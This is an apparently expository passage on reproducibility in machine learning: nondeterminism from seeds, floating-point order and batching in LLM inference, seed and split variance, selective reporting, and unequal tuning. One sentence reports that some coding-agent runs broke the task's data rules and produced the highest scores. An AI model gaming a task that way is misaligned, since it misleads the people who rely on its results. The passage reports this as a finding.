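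Agents may also help find errors that a rerun repeats. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured what share of the errors in policy evaluation papers AI checkers detect. Early in 2025 the best models found about 30% of them. By July 2026 one model found 99% in a test on papers with a single error each, and the lowest price of finding half the errors had fallen about 90-fold in a year. Such a checker could catch a mistake like the missing spreadsheet rows by reading the formulas, as Herndon, Ash and Pollin did.

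## Why can the same code on the same data give different numbers?

A computer that performs the same operations in the same order on the same inputs gives the same output every time. If model B makes 838 correct diagnoses instead of 840 in a rerun of the invented study, something changed unintentionally between the runs. The most likely causes are changes in the random numbers, the software or hardware, the data, or the order in which the computer adds numbers.

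### Random numbers

The simplest cause is an unset random seed. Most programs then take one from the operating system, so every run makes different random choices. Setting one seed may not be enough, because Python and its libraries NumPy and PyTorch each have their own pseudo-random number generator, and one program often uses all three.

The same seed can give different random numbers in different tools, even when they use the same algorithm. In *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) set the seed to 42 in four Python tools that all use the Mersenne Twister. The first number was 0.639 in Python's built-in module, 0.375 in NumPy's older interface, 0.542 in its newer one and 0.882 in PyTorch. The tools differ in how they turn a seed into the algorithm's internal state, which consists of 624 integers and a position. When Bertrand and colleagues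 copied a complete state into each tool, Python and both NumPy interfaces produced the same decimals. PyTorch still did not, because it builds its decimals from fewer bits. So if a programmer moves the invented team's code from the older NumPy interface to the newer one and keeps the seed, different patients will end up in the test set.

### Versions of the software, the hardware and the data

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists graphics processor models, driver versions and library updates among the things that alter low-level results even with fixed seeds. The number of processor threads (parallel streams of work) can matter too. In *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN Repeatability Study*, Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues (2025) used the popular library scikit-learn to group cases with the K-means method, 30 times with the same seed on the same machine. The results were identical to the last bit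 with one thread, but with four or more, at least one output varied on every dataset, by about 10⁻¹⁴. That difference is too small to notice in a table of results, but it can grow in later calculations that use the output.

Data can also change while the file name stays the same, because curators may correct labels or remove patients who withdraw their consent without renaming the file. Even a few changed records can matter. Suppose the invented hospital reviews its records and reverses the diagnosis of 10 of the 60 patients on whom B alone was right. A is now right on those 10 patients and B is wrong, so each model is alone in being right on 50 patients. Both score 830, and B has lost its lead with no change to the code. Authors can help others detect such changes by publishing a checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents that will almost certainly differ if any record does.

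### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most decimals as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 in the common 64-bit format), so the order of additions can change a sum. Horace He's 2025 article for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example with 1e20, a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The sum (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. Near 1e20, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 has no effect. In the second sum, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added.

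A computer can get different totals from the same numbers if it adds them in a different order, because it rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 makes 1004, which rounds to 1000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1000. If the computer adds the numbers in pairs, 1000 + 4 still rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 makes 8, and the sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. The true total is 1012.

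Graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, divide a long sum among many cores in whatever way is fastest, and this affects the order in which the numbers are added. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor with two cores that has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d. If this is its only sum, each core takes half of it, and the processor calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four such sums to do, each core takes whole sums and calculates a + b + c + d from left to right. The last few digits of the result can therefore depend on how much other work the processor has.

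### How a tiny difference grows

Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so a tiny difference can grow. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a network to classify small images, then repeated the training with everything the same except one weight (an adjustable number), which they changed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The accuracy of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the gap had almost closed, with accuracies of 90.12% and 90.0%.

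The two final scores are close, but the networks may still make different predictions. In a larger test, Summers and Dinneen let only the rounding vary, by leaving on a speed feature of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks. Pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 10.5% of the test images, compared with 10.7% for pairs that had started from different random weights. A hospital that retrained model B could therefore get nearly the same accuracy but make errors on different patients.

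Disturbances also tend to have less effect later in training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied networks partway through training, altered the copies slightly and trained both versions on the same examples in the same order. Altering a single weight early in training reliably led the two networks to different solutions, but the effect shrank rapidly when the change came later. Summers and Dinneen saw a much slower decline. Their runs still showed almost full variability after being identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data. This may be because they let the runs differ randomly from that point on, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. An ordinary rerun resembles Summers and Dinneen's experiment more closely, because rounding can differ at every step.

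Language models have a similar weakness when they generate text. They produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, but the output can still vary between runs. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two answers to the same question that diverged where two words had similar probabilities. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The texts continued to differ after that word because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next.

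Such flips are rare, but a single one can change much of the text that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then under realistic traffic. Usually the first few hundred tokens were the same in both runs, and some answers matched completely. After the first different token, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

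These differences can affect published scores. Yuan and colleagues tested models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes (the number of requests handled together). On a small set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across the set-ups was 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in 32-bit. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the figures were 1.04 and 0.12 points. Using more digits therefore makes flips much rarer but does not rule them out.

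### Why a language model varies at temperature zero

When a language model produces a token, the results of the kernels it uses (small programs that run on a graphics processor) do not depend on which of the processor's cores finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab showed this in 2025. In its test, multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical bits every time. Until then, the usual explanation for differing numbers was that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, which makes the order of addition unpredictable too.

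The kernels' results depend on batch size. A server saves time by processing requests from many users together, and the kernels divide their sums differently for large and small batches, as in the example with two cores. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. The server would give the same answers if it received the same requests at the same moments, but to a user who sends only one of those requests, the answer seems to vary at random.

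To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The remedy is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the attention step, where the model draws on earlier tokens, standard software might divide 1,000 tokens into four blocks of 250 for one batch and into a different number of blocks for the next. He fixed the block size at 256, so 1,000 tokens always make three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds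 took 55 with the first version of the kernels and 42 with an improved one.

### What inference software offers in late 2026

The two leading open programs for running language models adopted the idea quickly, but neither uses it by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes an optional mode, still in beta, for certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option, which also works above temperature zero if the user supplies a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, written by SGLang's developers, reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

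Other measurements are less favourable. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang switched the whole batch to slower kernels, cutting output by 56% for everyone. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% in vLLM. Their alternative, CoRun, keeps the fast kernels and pads every batch to the same size while the model generates text. Its output was 15 to 324% higher than that of vLLM's repeatable mode. The padding wastes work on a quiet server, so the method suits large jobs better than occasional questions.

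It is also unclear how far the repeatable modes can be trusted. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts while varying things that should not matter, such as the other requests in the batch and how the software split long prompts and reused stored results. They checked whether the model's next-token scores matched bit for bit, testing each repeatable mode with two interchangeable attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and Triton.

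| Identical pairs out of 784 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, repeatable mode, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, repeatable mode, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, repeatable mode, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, repeatable mode, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Vosti is the group's own program and comes with a computer-checked proof that its outputs do not depend on such variations. The failures on Gemma 3 do not contradict vLLM's list of tested models, which includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, but they mean that a researcher has to check the exact model and settings before relying on the mode. CoRun's guarantee, for example, does not extend to a different type of processor, kernel version or number format.

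### Hosted models that change or disappear

None of these options helps if the model changes. Many researchers use models hosted by a company, which can update or retire them. A researcher may then still have the code but no longer have access to the model that produced the results.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, examined 85 articles from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models. Eighteen of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. They repeated each of the five up to 30 times, or until the bill reached $500, and calculated the range that held 95% of the new results. They counted a published number as reproduced if it fell inside that range. No study was fully reproduced, two were partly reproduced and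 three were not reproduced.

The largest gap was in a study of how well models translate programs between programming languages. It reported success on 79.9% of translations from Python, while the reruns gave between 45.6% and 55.3%. The article named the model only as GPT-4, without a version, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. Nobody can now tell whether the original figure was wrong or came from a different model. Ten of the 18 sets of code did not specify an exact version, and at least four of the studies relied on a model that OpenAI had since retired. Stating the version would have removed the guesswork, but rerunning a study after its model is retired requires an archived copy, which researchers cannot make of a commercial model.

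These results come from five studies and one provider, so they don't give a general failure rate for hosted models. Missing files and unspecified library versions stopped more reruns than retired models did.

### For and against identical bits

Making runs exactly repeatable slows them down and takes effort, so researchers disagree about when it is worthwhile. The best argument for it is that it helps with debugging. Bertrand and colleagues imagine a researcher whose training runs mostly score between 91% and 94%, except for one that scores 74%. The cause might be an unlucky shuffle, bad initial values or a mistake in the code. If the researcher can repeat the bad run exactly, they can change one thing at a time until they find the cause. If they can't, they lose the evidence they need to find it.

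Bitwise identity is also useful for auditing. If a company's model gives an auditor a different answer from the one on record, the auditor needs to know whether the company altered the model or the server was merely busier. With bitwise identity, a single mismatch under the recorded conditions proves that something changed. Few tasks need this, though. Gond and colleagues name evaluation, auditing and automated software tests, and designed their system so that only requests that need repeatable answers incur the overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) also asks which parts of the process must be deterministic to meet a governance requirement, and what the trade-offs are.

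Some training methods also benefit from bit-for-bit agreement. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, and the software that generates those outputs often rounds differently from the software that trains the model on them. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway when this mismatch was left uncorrected, and ran smoothly when the two programs agreed to the last bit. However, a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse, and vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that a bitwise-identical run took 2.4 times as long as an ordinary one.

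Exact repeatability can also mislead. If the invented team fixes its seed and software perfectly, every rerun will give B 840, and a reader may take the number to be more certain than it is. Another equally reasonable seed might have given 838 or 845. The repeated 840 shows only what one arbitrary seed produces, while a hospital wants to know how good B usually is. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend several runs with random sampling, reported with an average and error bars, when resources allow. Otherwise, they suggest a single run at temperature zero in 32-bit format.

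A team can record the seed of every run, so that others can repeat any run exactly, and still base its claim on many seeds.

### Choosing a tolerance in advance

When getting identical bits is impossible or impractical, researchers have to decide how large a difference to accept. The ACM asks only for a "stated precision", so they choose the tolerance themselves. If they choose it after seeing the rerun, they can make almost any result pass or fail.

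Angermeir and colleagues derive the tolerance from repeated runs, which is a sound start, but their results show the method's limits. In a study of how well models detect security flaws, one measure ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so a published score of 75.2% passed, and 60% would have passed too. In a study of software that sorts log messages, the runs hardly varied, so a published score of 0.857 failed because the lowest rerun scored 0.862. For most purposes, though, the reruns in the second study agree better with the published score than those in the first.

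A tolerance should therefore allow for natural variation but be smaller than a difference that would affect the claim. Before publishing, the invented team could run its code 30 times with the same seed, on the types of machine that others are likely to use. Suppose A scores between 818 and 822, B between 838 and 842, and the lead stays between 17 and 23. The team could then state that a rerun should come within 2 patients of each published score and within 3 of the lead. This tolerance is strict enough, because a change of 3 patients would not alter the claim that B is better. The earlier example of a rerun with 819 and 833 would fail this test, and the team would look for a cause.

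If the lead had varied between 0 and 40 on the same seed, a tolerance that wide would be useless, and the team would have to average over many runs and apply the tolerance to the average. Even a well-chosen range gives occasional false alarms. If a new run varies in the same way as the first 30, the chance that a given number falls outside their range is at most 2 in 31, or about 6%. When a rerun checks several numbers, the chance that at least one falls outside its range is higher. A single near miss is therefore a reason to run the code again before suspecting the authors.

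## How much does a result move under new seeds and new data splits?

The invented team ran its comparison with one seed and one split, and B came out 2 points ahead of A. Exact reruns will give the same 2-point lead. To find out whether the lead holds under other reasonable choices, the team has to change the seed or the split, train both models again and compare the new lead with the old one. This tests statistical replicability without new patients. If B keeps winning by a similar margin, its lead does not depend on one lucky run. But every run uses the same hospital's records, so the test can only show that the finding is stable within one dataset.

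### Sources of variation

One model's lead over another depends on the seed, the data split, the tuning and the particular patients in the test set. Tuning means choosing the settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of each training step. Researchers usually try many settings and keep those that score best on a validation set, which is data used for neither training nor the final test. The settings they keep depend partly on which ones they happened to try.

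Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources on five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks and predicting how protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They changed one source at a time and kept the rest fixed. They used 200 seeds for each random element of training, and ran 20 independent tuning searches with each of three common search methods.

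Data sampling caused the most variance, measured by drawing new training sets from the data at random, with replacement, and testing on the cases left out. Initial weights usually caused less than half as much, and the order of the training cases and tuning each caused about as much as initial weights. On the three classification tasks, the spread from data sampling was close to what the standard-error formula for a proportion predicts from the size of the test set alone. So most of it probably came from having too few test cases, and little from changes in what the models had learned.

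With a large enough test set, the seed will matter more than the data split, because sampling error shrinks as the test set grows and the variation between seeds does not. Bouthillier and colleagues also found that the total variation was about as large as the typical gain of a published method over the previous best.

### The variance of an average over seeds

Suppose the team trains both models with k different seeds, tests every pair on the same 1,000 patients and averages the k leads. The variance of that average is

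T² + S²/k

where T is the standard error due to the finite test set and S is the standard deviation of the lead between seeds. Averaging divides only the second term by k, because the patients are the same in every run.

In the running example, T is the paired standard error, 1.0 point. If the seed made no difference, B's lead of 2 points would be 2.0 standard errors from zero (z = 2.0), just past the usual threshold of 1.96. Now suppose the lead varies by 1.5 points between seeds. The table shows the standard error of the average lead, and z if the average stays at 2 points.

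| Seeds | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 1.04 | 1.9 |

With one seed, the evidence for B is much weaker than the team thought. Ten seeds recover most of the loss, but no number of seeds brings the standard error below 1.0, because if these 1,000 patients happen to suit B, they will suit it in every run. Only more test patients can lower that limit. With 4,000 patients, T would be 0.5, and ten seeds would give a standard error of 0.7 (z = 2.9). With 4,000 patients but only one seed, the standard error would be 1.6, hardly lower than with 1,000.

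Many researchers calculate only the second term. They take the spread between seeds, divide it by the square root of k and report the result as the error of their comparison. For ten seeds this gives 1.5/√10, or 0.47 points, and a z of 4.2. That figure is correct for the narrower question of whether B would keep its lead over A on these same 1,000 patients if the team trained more models. It doesn't account for the chance that other patients would give a different answer.

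The formula slightly overestimates the limit. Some patients are borderline cases that a model gets right with one seed and wrong with the next. The team calculated its 1.0 from a single pair of models, so that figure includes some of this variation between seeds, which averaging over seeds removes. The real limit is therefore somewhat below 1.0, though still well above zero. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a longer formula that treats this variation as a separate term. It divides each source of variance by the number of times the researchers sampled that source, so the variance from test items is divided by the number of items, the variance from prompt wordings by the number of wordings, and the variance from combinations of the two by the number of pairs.

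### Reinforcement learning and image classification, 2017 to 2021

Reinforcement learning was the first area of modern AI where variation between seeds became a well-known problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of two different algorithms, and a significance test comparing them over the whole course of training gave a p-value of 0.0016.

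There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will show a larger difference between the groups than others. The experiment therefore shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do. Five seeds was a respectable number at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five or fewer.

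Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, tested whether a ranking based on one fixed seed can be trusted. They trained ten well-known image-classification networks on six datasets, with ten seeds for each combination. To imitate a typical paper, they picked one seed at random for each network and ranked the networks by accuracy, repeating this 1,000 times. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the ranking varied greatly between draws. It was more stable on CIFAR100, a harder dataset with 100 kinds of object, presumably because the gaps between networks are wider on a hard task. An exact rerun with the same seeds would reproduce a paper's ranking even if that ranking were due to chance.

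In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five influential algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, where most earlier papers had used three or five runs. By repeatedly drawing small groups from the 100 runs, they estimated the range of scores that a paper with few runs might have reported. Some published scores were far too high or too low. The published figures favoured an algorithm called OTR over one called DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better.

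Using few runs also biased the scores. Researchers usually summarized the benchmark by the median over its 26 games, and the median of a handful of noisy averages tends to be consistently too high or too low. Going from 5 to 100 runs shifted the expected score of an algorithm called SPR by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 advantage over a competitor.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median on this benchmark takes 50 to 100 runs, which few research groups can afford. They recommend reporting the interquartile mean instead, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, because it varies less. They also recommend reporting a confidence interval with every score.

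Bouthillier and colleagues used their 2021 measurements to simulate how often researchers draw the wrong conclusion. Comparing single runs showed an improvement in about 10% of cases where there was none, and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gain as large as the typical published one almost eliminated false alarms but missed about 90% of real improvements, because the threshold did not depend on the spread. They propose measuring how often one method beats the other when all sources of randomness vary, and accepting it if it wins at least 75% of the time and the confidence interval excludes 50%. This test missed about 30% of real improvements, with around 5% false alarms. If B's true lead is 2 points and single results vary by 1.8, B would win about 87% of such repeats. But the team could not claim this from one run, which gives no information about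 the spread.

### Seeds in language model training

Large language models are so expensive to train that many researchers train each version only once. Since 2025, several groups have repeated the training, and the size of the variation between runs differs greatly from group to group.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that the initial weights and the order of the data can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% in models trained from scratch at a scale a university can afford (1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens). Papers on new model designs often report gains of about 2% at this scale, so many of those gains could be noise. Allen-Zhu prefers to compare designs on synthetic tasks, which isolate one skill at a time and give much cleaner differences.

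Changing the seed can reverse the sign of one effect but not others. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), researchers compared 3-billion-parameter models trained on normal text with and without earlier training on artificial sequences, using three seeds for each. The earlier training produced large gains on two text-completion benchmarks with every seed. On a grammar test, its effect ranged from −0.3 points with one seed to +0.9 with another, so a single-seed study might have reported that the method harms grammar or that it helps.

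Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, which means they trained existing models further on new examples. Accuracy did not improve, so they assumed their training data were at fault and spent several weeks building five more datasets, none of which helped. They eventually trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain.

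Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of their 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 4.4. Bouthillier and colleagues found the reverse on their five tasks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, with this much variation between seeds, they would need about 11 seeds per version to detect their largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but they lacked the resources for either.

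Those numbers are uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If seed effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of 4.4 runs from about 2 to 28 points. Two of the scores were also nearly equal and the third was far lower, so the spread may come from an occasional training failure rather than ordinary variation between seeds, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect. Their other main finding held with all three seeds. The fine-tuned model reasoned in Greek, which the original models never did.

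*QLPO* (2026) shows the same contrast between a small effect and a large one. It introduces a training method meant to shorten a model's answers without making them worse. Over three seeds, one model's accuracy was 69.0 ± 0.4 with the new method and 68.7 ± 0.5 with the old one, so these runs don't establish whether accuracy improved. They do support the claim that answers got shorter, since the average length fell 27%, from 9,256 to 6,753 tokens, and the difference was more than twice the standard deviation of either figure.

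Some training barely depends on the seed. *WinDOM* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to find the right place to click on a screen, and accuracy varied by only 0.4 to 0.9 points across three seeds, depending on the test. But all three runs started from exactly the same partly trained model. The seed controlled only which 8,000 prompts the model practised on, their order and the random sampling of its answers, so the spread leaves out some of the randomness that other studies include. Readers can learn little from a small spread between seeds unless the paper also specifies what the seed controls.

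Other traits can vary more across seeds than accuracy does. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, or human-like errors of judgement, in models fine-tuned with three seeds. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, while general knowledge scores varied a little less. Averaging over the seeds recovered the pattern of the original fine-tuned models.

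The choice of when to stop training is also arbitrary. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures how much benchmark scores change between neighbouring training steps, across 30 benchmarks and 375 models. Averaging the outputs of several intermediate versions of a model consistently reduced this noise.

### Repeated runs of the same model

Language models add a source of variation that A and B do not have, because their answers, and so their scores, can change from run to run even without retraining. The effect is especially large for agents, which take many steps, each depending on the one before.

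Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of a combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not help. In one case, two runs of the same model produced 93 identical tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second solved the problem.

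At the median observed standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 9 runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 2 points. Detecting a 1-point improvement with the same probability takes 36 runs of each. A difference of 10 points is usually visible in a single run of each.

Benchmarks average over many tasks, so results on a single task can vary much more between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. They scored the results by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared three runs of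 one pairing with three of another, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. A reliable ranking would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing.

Comparisons are more dependable when the differences are large. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents on every task three times and ranked them by how much they sped up programs. The agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, but the best, second-best and worst agents were the same each time. Only agents with similar scores in the middle of the ranking swapped places. Average scores ranged from 12% to 36%, so the widest gaps were too large for this variation to reverse.

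An agent's average score can also stay steady across runs while its results on individual tests vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one agent had a mean quality score of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 tests, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Those passes and failures nearly cancelled out in the total, so the average is little help in predicting whether the agent will manage a particular job.

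The largest source of variance depends on how a test is scored. Messing broke down the variance in two tests. In a safety benchmark where AI models judge whether responses are acceptable, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreements between judges over particular items for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no judge, about 80% came from the choice of questions and 2.7% from the prompt, although four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. In the safety test and another on political ideology, the usual standard error was 53 to 70% too small because it left out the choice of judge and prompt.

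*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance between individual answers to repeated runs, but this does not necessarily contradict the studies of agents. The 1% covers only shifts that affect a whole run. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and answers that change from one run to the next would fall into that quarter. Much of the rest comes from some questions being harder than others, which matters little when two models answer the same questions, because the difficulty cancels out. A small share of the total variance can still be large compared with a 2-point lead.

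Separating the sources of variation in a score requires repeats of each. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits a score's variance into question difficulty, prompt wording and randomness between runs, but uses only one run for each combination. This counts any randomness between runs as an effect of wording, so *Brittlebench* treats its figure for wording as an upper limit.

### Choosing the best seed

Suppose A and B are equally good, and each model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.06 points across seeds, which gives the assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points in the lead. If the team trains A once and reports the best of ten runs of B, B will lead by about 1.6 points on average.

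Henderson and colleagues found that some researchers had reported only the best few of their runs in published work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this practice had reversed a comparison between two algorithms, CURL and DER. CURL's developers had scored it in a way that favoured its highest results, and it appeared to beat DER. DER did far better than CURL's published results when it was scored in the same way.

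Keeping the best run is reasonable if the aim is to get one good model. A hospital will install a single trained copy of B, so the team may as well train several and choose among them on a validation set, provided it then measures the chosen copy on patients who weren't used to choose it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested this with their agents. They discarded runs that broke the task's data rules, kept the best of three on the evaluation data and scored it on separate data. This reliably gave a better program than a single attempt, by 0.0081 AUC at the median, even though three runs were too few to tell which agent was better. They had to check for violations before choosing the best run, because the ten runs that broke the rules, out of 312, included the seven highest scores.

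### Tuning the new method more than the baseline

Researchers know their own method best and have the most reason to make it work. If they try 20 settings for B and use the default for A, B gets an advantage that has nothing to do with the method. Suppose both models' accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across settings. The best of 20 settings will on average be 1.9 points better than a setting picked at random, which is almost all of B's lead. You can't detect this problem by running more seeds, because the badly tuned A will lose every time.

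The effect can be far larger than this. Henderson and colleagues trained an algorithm called PPO to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. It earned an average reward of 2,790 with one size of network and only 61 with a larger one. They also ran three implementations of another algorithm, TRPO, on the running robot with the same size of network, and the average rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. A new algorithm would therefore most easily outperform TRPO in a comparison that used the third implementation.

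Equal tuning has overturned published rankings. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent describe a 2018 study by Melis and colleagues, who tuned several language models with the same automatic procedure and found that the LSTM, a standard older design, could be as good as newer ones that had supposedly beaten it. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent found a smaller effect in their own image-classification experiments, which compared networks once with settings that suited one family and once with separate, equal tuning for each network. The favoured family did not stand out even with its own settings, and the networks' scores overlapped about as much either way. Unequal tuning therefore does not always decide a comparison, but the only way to find out is to tune both methods equally.

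### Treating overlapping splits as independent

Instead of changing seeds, the team could draw new splits. Suppose the hospital has 5,000 records, and each split puts 4,000 in the training set and 1,000 in the test set. On average, two splits share 3,200 training records and 200 test records. Their results are therefore correlated, and ten splits provide much less information than ten fresh samples from the same hospital or samples from ten different hospitals.

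Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average over k correlated results as

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

where V is the variance of a single result and ρ is the average correlation between two results. If ρ is zero, the second term vanishes and the variance shrinks steadily. Otherwise it never falls below ρV. The formula for seeds is a special case, in which the shared test patients cause the correlation. For the running example, V is 3.25 and ρ is 0.31.

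If the same values hold for the splits, 100 splits give a standard error of about 1.0 point and a z of 2.0. But the team sees only the spread among the 100 leads, which is 1.5 points. If it treats the leads as independent, it gets a standard error of 0.15 and a z of 13. It could then make the evidence look as strong as it liked by drawing more splits from the same 5,000 records. Colliot and colleagues warn about the same mistake in repeated cross-validation.

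Varying the split is still better than varying only the seed. Bouthillier and colleagues compared an ideal procedure, which repeats everything including the tuning, with procedures that tune once and then repeat only the training. Changing only the initial weights, however many times, never matched more than about two full repeats. Changing the split matched 2 to 10, depending on the task, and changing everything except the tuning matched 2 to 100. Varying more random elements helps because it makes the results less alike, which lowers ρ. For 100 repeats, the procedure that tunes once took 21 hours of computing and the ideal one took 1,070.

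### What papers report

Bjarnason and colleagues found that a single run per task is standard in research papers, company announcements of new models and public leaderboards. Messing surveyed ten language model benchmarks and found that none separated the effects of prompt wording and temperature. Two of them, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, reported confidence intervals that reflected the choice of test items.

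Research on older kinds of machine learning has similar gaps. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 randomly chosen papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. About 45% used formal statistical inference. Only one paper had none of the problems the audit checked for, and the median paper had four.

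Error bars do not always help, because readers may not know what they include. The McDermott survey's figures for reported variance, for example, do not show what the authors had varied. On one conference checklist, reproduced in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), authors are asked to name the source of the variation, such as the split, the initial weights or the whole run. That paper's ± values are standard deviations across seeds, so a reader who mistook them for standard errors would think the averages less precise than they are. The paper calculates them with the formula that divides by the number of seeds instead of one less, which makes them 18% smaller when there are three seeds.

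If a repository contained a different seed or split from the one behind the published score, its own tests would probably still pass. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) made small deliberate changes to published research code and ran the tests or example scripts that came with it. One change raised a seed by 1, another stopped the program from balancing the classes between training and test sets, and others altered the number of cross-validation folds or allowed a newer version of a library. Of 23 changes that had a real effect on the program, the checks detected 2. Shulepov stresses that the results may still be reproducible, since most such checks are meant to test whether the code runs.

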